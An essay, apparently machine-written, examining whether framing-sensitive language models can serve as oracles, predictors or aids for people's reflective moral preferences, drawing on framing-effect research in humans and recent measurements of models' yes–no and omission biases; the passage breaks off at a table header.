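# Framing-sensitive AI as a guide to what people would want on reflection

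## What is a reflective preference, and how could an AI guide someone to one?

A reflective preference is one that a person holds and endorses, or would hold and endorse, after careful and informed reflection. It can differ from what the person wants right now. After a quarrel, for example, a woman may want to cut off her brother even though she knows she would want him in her life once she had calmed down and heard his side. Philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for a person and, in some theories, what is morally right. Outside philosophy, people facing a hard choice often want help working out what they would stand by later. Some now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

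Language models often change their answer to a moral question when someone rewords it without changing anything that matters morally. That gives some reason to doubt that their answers reveal much about what a person would think on reflection. But people's moral judgments also shift with wording, and people still ask their friends for advice. Whether sensitivity to wording disqualifies a model as a guide depends a good deal on what the guide is meant to do.

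### The disease problem

The best-known example of a verdict that shifts with wording is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 chose between Programs A and B, while another group of 155 read the same story and chose between Programs C and D.

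| Program | What the students read | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that none will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will | 78% |

A and C are the same program, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. B and D are also the same, because each gives a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. So anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Yet 72% of students chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% chose it when they were described as deaths. Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment didn't show any individual reversing their choice. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have answered differently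 on the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman trace the shift to how people value gains and losses. Saving 600 lives doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. In the same way, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three risk of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

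A framing effect is a change of judgment that comes from the presentation of a case, when the presentation makes no relevant difference. Two presentations that differ in nothing relevant to the judgment are equivalent framings, and framing sensitivity is the tendency of a person or a model to show framing effects. The condition about relevance is easy to skip over. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled experiments on moral framing and left out any study whose two versions changed the facts, for instance by putting 15 workers rather than 5 in the path of a runaway trolley. Someone who answers those two cases differently is responding to the number of workers. (Researchers also dispute whether two logically equivalent wordings always convey the same information.)

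Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to perspective. If two mountains seem to change in relative height as a traveller moves, she will conclude that at least one of her impressions is wrong, even if she can't tell which. But mountains have a true height, and there is no comparable standard for choosing between a certain rescue and a gamble. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who discover that they have reversed themselves generally wish their preferences didn't depend on the frame, but often don't know which preference to give up. Consistency alone can't settle this, because they could consistently choose the certain option (A and C) or the gamble (B and D). They need to know which preference they would keep if they thought the matter through properly.

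### Two accounts of thinking it through

One way to define "properly" is to imagine the person with all the facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines A+, a version of an ordinary person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though he also knows how little Lonnie likes the idea. Loeb (1995) groups the account with other "full-information" theories and cites Richard Brandt's related view that a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

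It matters that A asks A+ for advice rather than copying him. A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but A may badly need it. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is fundamental. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) defends the "example model", on which people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational, against Michael Smith's "advice model", on which they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise.

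In Smith's version, what is desirable is what a person would desire if her beliefs contained no ignorance or error and her desires also formed a coherent, unified whole. When he set this out in a book thirty years ago, he claimed that everyone who met this standard would end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says he now thinks his argument for that claim failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who examine each other's premises as carefully as they can. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, and the other a contractualist, who looks for principles that people can justify to one another. The book gave no independent way to tell which of them had gone wrong. Smith still believes that all reflective agents share the same moral obligations, but he now argues for this from the nature of agency. Unless such an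 argument works, what people would want on reflection has to be worked out separately for each person.

The other account is the method of reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from her considered judgments, which she makes in conditions that favour judging well, when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. She looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment clash, she can revise either. In the "wide" form of the method, which Rawls preferred, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background beliefs about subjects such as psychology and economics. Any of her judgments, principles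 and background beliefs can be revised, and she reaches reflective equilibrium when they all fit one another. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every argument for it.

Take a student who would choose A on one sheet and D on the other. She might accept the principle that only the odds and the number of survivors matter, and see that her two choices can't both stand. If she also thinks it wrong to gamble with lives when a certain rescue is available, she'll give up D. A classmate who thinks it wrong to write off 400 people for certain will give up A. Learning about framing effects can itself play a part, as Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, points out: a theory of how framing works is a background belief that can lower a person's trust in one of her judgments. Both students come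 out more consistent than they went in, and they still disagree. (Philosophers dispute whether reflection has to end in consistency at all.)

The two accounts differ in how much an outsider could help. There could be a fact about what A+ would want for A even if A never reflects, and someone else could in principle know it. But a person can reach reflective equilibrium only through her own judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an argument that doesn't persuade her doesn't change her equilibrium, however elegant it is. Smith connects the two by treating ordinary people's search for equilibrium as an attempt to simulate ideal reasoners.

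Railton's account of Lonnie concerns what is good for a person, but people also reflect on what would be wrong. Smith's work gives a reason to treat the two questions together. On his view, a coherent person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable, so when an argument changes her mind about what is worth bringing about, her desires should change too. A moral judgment she would stand by therefore bears directly on her reflective preferences.

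*Good advice and rational action* (2000) argues against Smith that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, so they take advice from other people. This lack of access is why anyone needs a guide.

### A daughter asks twice

In an invented case, a woman looks after her father, who has dementia, in the house where he has lived for forty years. She asks a language model whether it would be wrong to move him into a care home. The model answers "no", and mentions his safety and her exhaustion. A few days later she asks whether it would be wrong not to move him. The model answers "no" again, but this time mentions familiar rooms and his fear of strangers. Nothing about her father, the care home or her own situation has changed.

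Taken literally, the answers are compatible, since perhaps neither course would be wrong. But she can follow only one course, and she took the answer about moving him to mean "go ahead and move him" and the answer about not moving him to mean "keep him at home". The advice, as she understood it, reversed because she added "not" to the question. The case is plausible because researchers have measured a tendency in language models to answer "no" to moral questions whether the question is about doing something or not doing it.

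The daughter is also far from Rawls's favourable conditions. She is tired and upset, and her daily life depends on the outcome. So a guide that worked out what she is inclined to do today and agreed with it would not be telling her what she would endorse on reflection.

### Oracle, predictor or aid

If she moves her father because the model told her that it wouldn't be wrong, she is using the model as an oracle, meaning that she takes its verdict as the one she would reach on reflection. This works only if the two verdicts match. They might match because everyone who reflects well reaches the same answer and the model has reflected well, or because the model's values happen to be close to hers. As Smith's two philosophers illustrate, good reasoning may not be enough to produce a match.

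Better training would not close the gap by itself either. Brophy argues that developers already do something like reflective equilibrium when they write principles for a model, have it criticise its answers against them, and retrain it, though he thinks current methods leave too little room for revising the principles. Even if developers fixed that, the model would fit their own considered judgments, which may differ from the daughter's. An oracle should give her the same verdict on her choice whichever way she asks. That verdict could be that either course is permissible, but then the model has to state this plainly both times, because two bare "no"s would leave her to guess.

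A predictor has the narrower job of estimating what this particular daughter would endorse, regardless of the model's own judgment, much as a sister who disagrees with her may still know what she'll decide. It doesn't have to be right about the ethics of dementia care, but it needs to know a lot about her, including what she promised her father, what she thinks children owe their parents, and how she would react to a visit to the care home. It also has to work out how her view would change as she learned more. Railton thinks this is feasible in small steps, since it is fairly clear what Lonnie would want if he learned one fact about milk. He suggests that many such steps might add up to the fully informed A+, but only if their order doesn't affect the result, which he admits is a big "if". He also warns that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to alter the preferences one expresses,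 so even asking the daughter may change what the predictor is trying to estimate.

A predictor could slip into the easier task of forecasting what the daughter would say if someone asked her tomorrow. The disease problem shows why that isn't the same. Someone could have predicted perfectly that 72% of the students would choose A on one sheet and 22% would choose C on the other, without knowing which preference they would keep after seeing both. So the predictor should give the daughter an estimate of her settled view, with its uncertainty, and the estimate shouldn't depend on how she words the question. If the model gives a 70% chance that she would come to prefer the move, it can't give more than a 30% chance that she would come to prefer that he stay. As predictions, the two "no"s together mean that she would end up thinking neither course wrong. That may be true, but the model would need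 evidence for it in what she has said about herself, and she has said very little so far, so it should mostly be asking her questions.

An aid supplies cases, objections, principles or comparisons and leaves every judgment to her. This role fits best with reflective equilibrium, which she has to reach through her own judgments. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests how much a comparison can change people's choices. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance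 of losing $750, $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the two totals written out, all of them chose the better one without being told what to prefer.

The daughter's problem is probably harder to resolve than that. Tversky and Kahneman say that for the disease problem, unlike the gambles, comparing the frames doesn't make it obvious which preference to abandon. An aid could still put her two questions side by side and ask whether she sees them as the same choice. It could ask what her father said he wanted before he became ill, whether she would blame a friend who moved her own father, and what change in his condition would alter her answer. It need not tell her what to choose, but it should give her accurate facts about the care home and about what care in the house would involve, along with a fair selection of the considerations on each side. An aid that lists only the dangers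 of staying at home can push her toward the move without recommending it.

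## Why might framing sensitivity disqualify an AI as a guide?

The daughter who asked twice about the care home could complain that, if she understood the model correctly, it can't have been right both times, and she has no way to tell which time it was wrong. Philosophers developed this complaint into an argument about people long before chatbots existed.

### An argument about human intuitions

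Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, published an influential version in 2008. His target is moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. An intuitionist might say this of the belief that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong, since it's hard to know what further reason anyone could give for it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

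1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, they aren't justified unless we can infer them from something else we believe.
2. Where framing effects sway our moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects sway them in many circumstances.
4. We should be aware that they do.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions aren't justified without such an inference.

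In this debate, a belief is unreliable if it is too likely to be false. That is normally hard to establish in ethics because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check beliefs against, but inconsistency can be evidence of it. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track with one person on it. People are more likely to approve of pulling the lever when the question mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one, though they know in both cases that five will live and one will die. Someone who would answer differently under the two descriptions must be wrong under one of them. Demaree-Cotton notes that, strictly speaking, the two answers conflict only because anyone who calls an act wrong is also committed to calling it wrong under an equivalent description, just as she would be if someone read her the story in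 a Scottish accent.

In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong restated the argument so that it applied to every individual moral belief. *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann 2017) describes his analogy. If 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California, and all I know about a glass of wine is that someone bought it there, I should put the chance that it is Californian at 60%. I should change that number only if I learn something more specific, such as that the shop sells mostly Italian wine. Likewise, he argues, if a large share of moral beliefs are false, a person should assume that any given one has a large chance of being false unless she has special evidence about it.

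Hermann finds this an odd picture of how people relate to their own moral beliefs, because people assign those beliefs odds of being correct only in unusual circumstances. Her objection is much weaker against an AI guide, because the model's verdicts aren't the daughter's own beliefs. Finding out how often such verdicts are wrong is an ordinary way for the daughter to decide how much to trust them.

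### How often does the frame decide?

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but challenges the second. Hardly anyone thinks a justified belief has to come from a perfectly reliable source, because then we could hardly trust our eyes. So the existence of framing effects alone doesn't settle much. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* draw a comparison with judgments of distance, which can shift when the scene includes another person who can reach the object. Whether such an effect undermines a whole class of judgments depends partly on how strong it is.

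Demaree-Cotton therefore amends the premise: moral intuitions are unreliable if they are sufficiently likely to be *determined* by a frame. A frame determines someone's belief if they would have formed a belief inconsistent with their actual one had only the frame been different. Sinnott-Armstrong must then show that this is likely in many circumstances, which she says he only assumed.

To estimate how likely framing is to change a moral judgment, Demaree-Cotton used published experiments. In one, from 1996, Nick sells Kathy a car and lies about a defect that makes a third of such cars break down. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point difference,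 she inferred that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of having the order determine their judgment, and a 78% chance of judging the same way regardless. Over the thirty significant effects she collected, the chance of judging the same way ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. She left out studies that asked people what they would choose, including the disease problem, because choosing an option isn't the same as judging it morally right.

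Demaree-Cotton thinks an 80% chance that a different framing wouldn't change a moral judgment is enough for a first, defeasible justification, though she admits that her intuitions about the cut-off aren't strong. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if the believer should give it a 45% chance of being wrong, and a 20% chance of a changed judgment looks comfortably below that. Demaree-Cotton also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than the ones in her survey, because laboratory dilemmas are strange and difficult, and because framing effects outside ethics tend to shrink when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. I doubt this reassurance extends to AI guides.

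 People mostly want guidance on hard cases, and the personal stake belongs to the daughter, not to the model.

### From flips to errors

In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) points out that Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure measures consistency, but she ends up treating it as reliability. The two are different because a person can be consistently wrong.

Suppose that every case has one right verdict, that the guide answers yes or no, and that it meets two equivalent framings equally often. Its flip rate, *f*, is the share of cases in which its verdict changes between the two. In a case that flips, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the guide errs half the time. In a case that doesn't flip, it is either right under both framings or wrong under both. If *w* is the share of these stable cases that it gets wrong, then

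average error rate = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*) × *w*

Since *w* can't be less than zero, the error rate is at least *f*/2. A flip rate of 20% means an error rate of at least 10%. If the guide also gets a tenth of the stable cases wrong, the total is 18%, and if it gets all of them wrong, the total is 90%. So a guide that is 80% consistent could be right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time.

Framing alone would produce Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate only if the answer flipped in 90% of cases. Framing can never guarantee an error rate above 50%, which is why Andow says that evidence of framing effects can't by itself show that intuitions are wrong more often than right. Even a 50% rate would require every case to flip, and Demaree-Cotton suspects that some people arrive at that figure too quickly, by reasoning that two frames produce opposite answers and only one can be correct.

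The assumption that the guide meets both framings equally often also matters. If the daughter only ever asks whether it would be wrong to *move* her father, then in a case where the verdict depends on the wording, she will always get the same answer, and it could be wrong every time. Real questions also differ in more than one respect, and Demaree-Cotton considers the worry that several frames might affect a judgment at once. If each of three features of a question had an independent 20% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so is 49% (1 − 0.8³). But she knew of no research on how such frames combine, so the independence is a guess.

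The *f*/2 minimum holds whatever causes the change, because one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong even if the conflict arose by chance. Language models often generate their answers with some randomness, and may give a different verdict when someone repeats the identical question. To attribute flips to the wording, a researcher has to show that the flip rate exceeds the model's self-disagreement, which is the rate at which its verdict changes when the question stays the same.

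### Why two groups don't reveal the flip rate

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to how Demaree-Cotton draws conclusions about individuals from differences between groups. They argue that a difference between two groups isn't equivalent to the chance that a frame determines a random person's judgment, and that it hides differences in how susceptible people are to framing.

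The disease problem shows how much it can hide. In one group 72% chose the certain rescue, and in the other 22% did. Imagine 100 people whose answers to both versions would match those percentages. The number who would flip depends on how the answers pair up:

| Answers to the "saved" and "die" versions | Fewest flips | Most flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain option on both | 22 | 0 |
| Certain option, then gamble | 50 | 72 |
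| Gamble, then certain option | 0 | 22 |
| Gamble on both | 28 | 6 |
| **People who flip** | **50** | **94** |

In both columns, 72 people choose the certain option on the first version and 22 choose it on the second. So the experiment is compatible with anywhere from 50% to 94% of people changing their choice between versions.

Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the lowest possible share of people whose answers depend on the frame, because it assumes that nobody moves against the trend. For the story about the car, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. In one study in her survey, two groups of ethics PhDs read cases in different orders, and 38% of each group endorsed a principle about luck and punishment. As many as 76% of the PhDs could still have answered differently if they had read the other order. The high figures require many people to react to the frame in the opposite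 way from everyone else, which seems unlikely when the wording is "saved" or "die". Still, her estimate of 80% stability is the highest figure consistent with the data.

The remedy is to ask the same people both questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this in *Moral framing effects within subjects* because they think comparisons between groups can't give an accurate estimate on their own. A person's first answer may influence their second, but researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by presenting the two framings in separate conversations that share no memory, then counting how often the model's answer changes.

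Even then, an average can mislead. Demaree-Cotton points out that her 20% figure might mean frames determine everyone's judgments a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always vulnerable. A model's flips could likewise cluster in one kind of case. If it rarely flips on questions about lying but often does on questions about caring for parents, its overall flip rate will make it look safer to the daughter than it is.

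### Changes that a flip rate misses

A frame can also change how strongly someone holds a view without reversing it, so counting only reversals could miss its effect. Andow imagines a survey in which 1 means "strongly disagree" and 6 means "strongly agree". If the average answer is 1.2 under one framing and 2.5 under another, people disagree both times, but much less strongly the second time.

The strength of an intuition matters because people weigh their intuitions against each other. In Andow's example, John and Jane both think it is wrong to claim state benefits without being entitled to them, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels the first much more strongly and Jane the second, so they will probably design different benefits systems. If wording can change how strongly someone feels an intuition, it can change the moral conclusions they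 reach, even if they still have all the same intuitions.

Andow suggests that philosophers could ignore the strength of their intuitions and rely only on the direction, though he doubts that they could fully manage it. This wouldn't help with a predictor, which has to estimate how likely the daughter is to endorse each option. If its estimate for an option fell from 90% to 55% because she reworded her question, it would still rank that option first, but she would be foolish to treat the two estimates alike.

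### The argument against an AI guide

Adapted to a model, the case for disqualification has four premises:

1. The model's verdicts flip between equivalent framings.
2. Such flips are errors.
3. Errors in the model's own verdicts carry over to its account of what the person would endorse.
4. The resulting error rate is too high for the role the model is meant to play.

If all four are true, the model is unfit for that role.

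The first premise is empirical, and the size of the effect matters more than its existence. In people, McDonald and colleagues found only a small average effect of positive versus negative wording after correcting for publication bias. The second premise can be challenged if some cases have no single right verdict, or if two wordings that look equivalent convey different information.

The fourth can't come from statistics alone. McDonald and colleagues say that how much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes, so a rate that is tolerable when mistakes do little harm may be unacceptable when they could break up a family. In an earlier commentary, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues replied to the philosopher Joshua May, who holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and in small ways. They argue that framing would cause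 trouble even if he were right about the numbers. An 18% error rate might be fine for advice on whether to apologise to a neighbour, but it is a lot for a decision about where a man with dementia will spend the rest of his life, particularly if he can't go home afterwards.

### Judging a case and predicting a person

The third premise has no counterpart in Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, because he was asking whether people can trust their own judgments. The premise is trivially true for an oracle, since its verdict is its account of what the daughter would endorse, but it might well be false for a predictor.

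Suppose the daughter has a friend who can't make up her mind about care homes. The friend favours them when she hears about an elderly man falling downstairs and opposes them when she hears about lonely residents. But she has known the daughter for thirty years. She knows that the daughter promised her father he could stay in his house, and that the daughter has never forgiven herself for breaking a promise to her mother. The friend may predict quite accurately that the daughter would come to regret the move, and stick to this however anyone words the question. The daughter's uncle has always believed that children must look after their parents at home, and his verdict never changes. If he assumes that everyone would agree with him after enough thought, he'll be a poor predictor for anyone who wouldn't.

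So a model acting as a judge could change its verdict with the framing in 40% of cases, and therefore be wrong in at least 20% of its verdicts, while still predicting a particular person's settled views correctly 90% of the time. Both can be true because its verdicts are compared with the right answers to the cases, while its predictions are compared with the views that person would settle on.

Framing effects on a model's own verdicts probably carry over somewhat to its predictions of the daughter's. A model that knows little about her may use its own verdict as a guess at hers. The same quirk could also affect both tasks directly, since a model that tends to answer "no" when asked whether an act is wrong may do the same when asked whether the daughter would *think* it wrong. She also supplies most of what the model knows about her, so a description she writes after a bad night may skew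 the prediction as well as the verdict.

Researchers could test whether a given model has this problem. They could present the same cases under equivalent framings, ask the model for its own verdict and, separately, for a prediction of what a particular person would endorse, and compare how often each answer changes with the framing. If the predictions stayed the same where the verdicts changed, that would be evidence against premise 3 for that model. Stable predictions could still be wrong, so the researchers would also need to check them against what people endorse after reflecting.

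If the predictions do flip, though, the argument gets stronger in one respect, because someone who doubts that there is a single right answer about the care home can still accept that there is a fact about what the daughter would come to endorse. Conflicting predictions of that fact can't both be right, even if they are probabilities. Suppose that when she asks about moving her father, the model gives a 70% chance that she would come to prefer the move, and when she asks about him staying, it gives a 60% chance that she would prefer him to stay. The second answer implies at most a 40% chance that she would prefer the move, so the two estimates miss the correct probability by at least 15 points on average, whatever it is.

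### Worthless, discounted or unfit for one role

How damaging the argument is depends on the conclusion someone draws from it, the most extreme being that the model's output is worthless. On a yes-or-no question where either answer is equally likely to be right, a verdict carries no information if it is wrong half the time, and framing alone guarantees that error rate only if the verdict flips in every case. Even if the output is useful in general, it can be worthless in a particular case. Once the daughter has seen both answers, they cancel out unless she has some reason to trust one wording more than the other.

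A more moderate conclusion is that she should discount what the model tells her. Asking the question both ways helps, because it gives her the sort of special evidence that Sinnott-Armstrong's wine buyer gets from learning about the shop. If the model's answers flip in 20% of cases and are wrong in 10% of the stable ones, a verdict she hasn't checked has an 18% chance of being wrong, while one that stays the same after rewording has a 10% chance. But she can't find out the error rate for stable answers by rewording questions, because when the model is stable but its values differ from hers, it will give her the same unsuitable answer every time.

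The argument best supports a narrower conclusion, that the model is unfit for one role. It applies most directly to an oracle, where premise 3 needs no further evidence. To count against a predictor, it needs evidence about the model's predictions, and a high flip rate in the model's moral verdicts is at most a reason to look for that evidence. An aid gives no account of what the daughter would endorse, so premise 3 does not apply to it. A case against the model as an aid would have to start from the fact that the considerations it offered her changed when she reworded the question.

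## How much do moral verdicts change with framing in people and in language models?

The more often a model's verdicts flip between equivalent framings, the stronger the case against relying on them. Psychologists have measured framing effects in people for over forty years. Measurements of language models are much newer, and most use different cases and count changes differently, so the resulting percentages often aren't comparable.

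### Lives saved and lives lost

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on people from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described the same options in positive terms, such as lives saved, and in negative terms, such as lives lost. The researchers converted the results to Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average answers divided by the spread of the answers. The average *d* was 0.50 where separate groups read the two versions. On a yes-or-no question, this means that about 60% say yes under one wording and about 40% under the other, if people would otherwise split evenly and the strength of their views follows a bell curve.

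The real average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues found suspiciously few small studies with weak effects, and a cluster of studies at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They estimated which results were missing, added 93 hypothetical ones, and got a *d* of 0.22, or about 54% against 46% in the same example. The correction involves some guesswork, since small studies can find bigger effects for reasons other than selective publication, but the corrected effect was still clearly above zero.

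By this standard, the original result for the disease problem is an outlier. A fall from 72% to 22% corresponds to a *d* well above 1, whereas experiments with the same problem averaged 0.55. All other scenarios averaged 0.46, but most of them changed only the catastrophe or the number of lives. Over four-fifths of the results came from the disease problem or these variants, so the meta-analysis mostly measures reactions to one kind of story. Only 25 results came from scenarios with no lives at risk. Their average (0.43) was close to the average for life-and-death scenarios (0.51), which gives some, but not strong, reason to expect framing effects in questions about care homes too.

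Students were about as susceptible to framing effects as everyone else, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that academic expertise reduced these effects in the dilemmas they tested.

### Asking the same person again

Nineteen of the 109 articles asked the same people about both versions, and in those *d* averaged 0.67. This isn't directly comparable to the *d* for people who saw only one version, because it is divided by how much people's *changes* vary rather than how much their answers vary. So the 0.67 doesn't show that people are more susceptible to framing when they see both versions.

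Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But people also change their answers when nobody rewords the question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often this happens by giving 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants used a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning "neither", to rate whether the character should make the sacrifice. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with new names for the characters.

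On average, 14% of participants moved to the opposite side of the scale. The share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and more than half reversed at least one of their six judgments. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, so these were not just small shifts around the middle.

Most of the evidence suggests that participants were not changing their minds for good reasons after thinking the dilemmas over during the week. When 241 of them answered a third time, the odds of a reversal were about five times as high for judgments that had already reversed once as for those that had not. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong grant that some of the instability may be measurement error, because people may take less care over an online survey than over a real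 decision.

This 14% is a human version of self-disagreement, and it affects how to read a flip rate. If people answered two versions of a dilemma a week apart and 20% of them reversed, most of those reversals might have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Comparing group averages avoids this problem because random changes in opposite directions cancel out, but real framing effects in opposite directions cancel out too.

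Subtracting self-disagreement from the flip rate seems like the obvious correction, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose that a person or a model answers "yes" with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other, and that each answer is independent of the last. The chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The chance that two answers to the same wording differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first wording and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second. It follows that

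flip rate − average self-disagreement = (*p* − *q*)²

A wording change can have a fairly large effect even when the flip rate is only slightly above self-disagreement. If a rewording lowers the chance of a "yes" from 90% to 60%, the flip rate is 42%. Self-disagreement is 18% under the first wording and 48% under the second, or 33% on average. The flip rate exceeds that average by only 9 points, although the probability moved by 30, because the excess is the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09).

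### "No" to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to language models. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

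Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good, and in these the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. In these the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

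Omission bias isn't itself a framing effect, since a model could favour inaction consistently, however people word the question. But if "yes" always stands for acting, a model that simply tends to say "no" will look as if it favours inaction. Asking the question in both directions separates the two. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* has a simple example, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem:

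| Tendency | Do you leave the call to help? | Do you stay on the call instead of helping? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours acting | Yes | No |
| Favours inaction | No | Yes |
| Leans toward "no" | No | No |

The two "no"s in the last row contradict each other, because you have to either stay on the call or leave it. (The daughter's two answers about the care home were at least logically compatible.)

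In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models. Most models leaned toward "no", so their decisions depended on which option "yes" stood for. People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording but didn't lean toward "no". A third study, with 491 participants, found the same pattern in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the lean toward "no".

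The researchers asked the models both to advise people and to emulate participants in the experiment. Dolan reports that the biases persisted across prompting methods but gives no separate figures for advice and emulation. If the models still lean toward "no" when emulating people, they predict people badly, because people don't lean that way. That would be some evidence that quirks in a model's own verdicts carry over to its predictions. But emulating an anonymous participant is a different task from predicting what a particular woman would settle on, given a lot of information about her and her father.

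### Where the "no" comes from

Developers usually build a chatbot by first training a model to continue huge amounts of text, then fine-tuning it (training it further) to behave as a helpful assistant. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to see which stage produced the biases. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Neither bias appeared in the version with only the first stage of training or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

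Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, the bias seems to come from the particular training that turns a model into a chatbot. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of that training is responsible. Maier told Dolan that developers can't rely on people's ratings of a model's responses to detect such biases. That makes sense, because someone who rates one answer at a time could find both "no, he'd be less safe at home" and "no, he'd miss his familiar rooms" reasonable, and the conflict is only visible when the two answers are compared.

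*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to correct in models than social biases, partly because they pervade language. This seems too pessimistic for the yes–no bias, since the version of Llama trained only to continue text didn't have it. Developers could presumably train a model on matched pairs of questions and reward it for compatible answers. This wouldn't guarantee good advice, because a model that always favoured inaction would earn the full reward. The article also points out that choosing which biases to remove is partly an ethical decision.

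### Rewriting everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report more detailed flip rates in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. Each model could find the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one at fault, or answer that it couldn't give a verdict.

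A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts. Some rewrites changed surface details, for instance by adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the point of view, either by replacing the forum's jargon with a plain "Am I at fault?" or by retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict. (A further set added cues such as other people's opinions of the narrator. These flipped 10.8% of verdicts, but they give the model new information, so they aren't equivalent framings.)

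| Model | Three repeats not all the same | Flips: surface details | Flips: point of view | Flips: explanation before verdict | Flips: instructions moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
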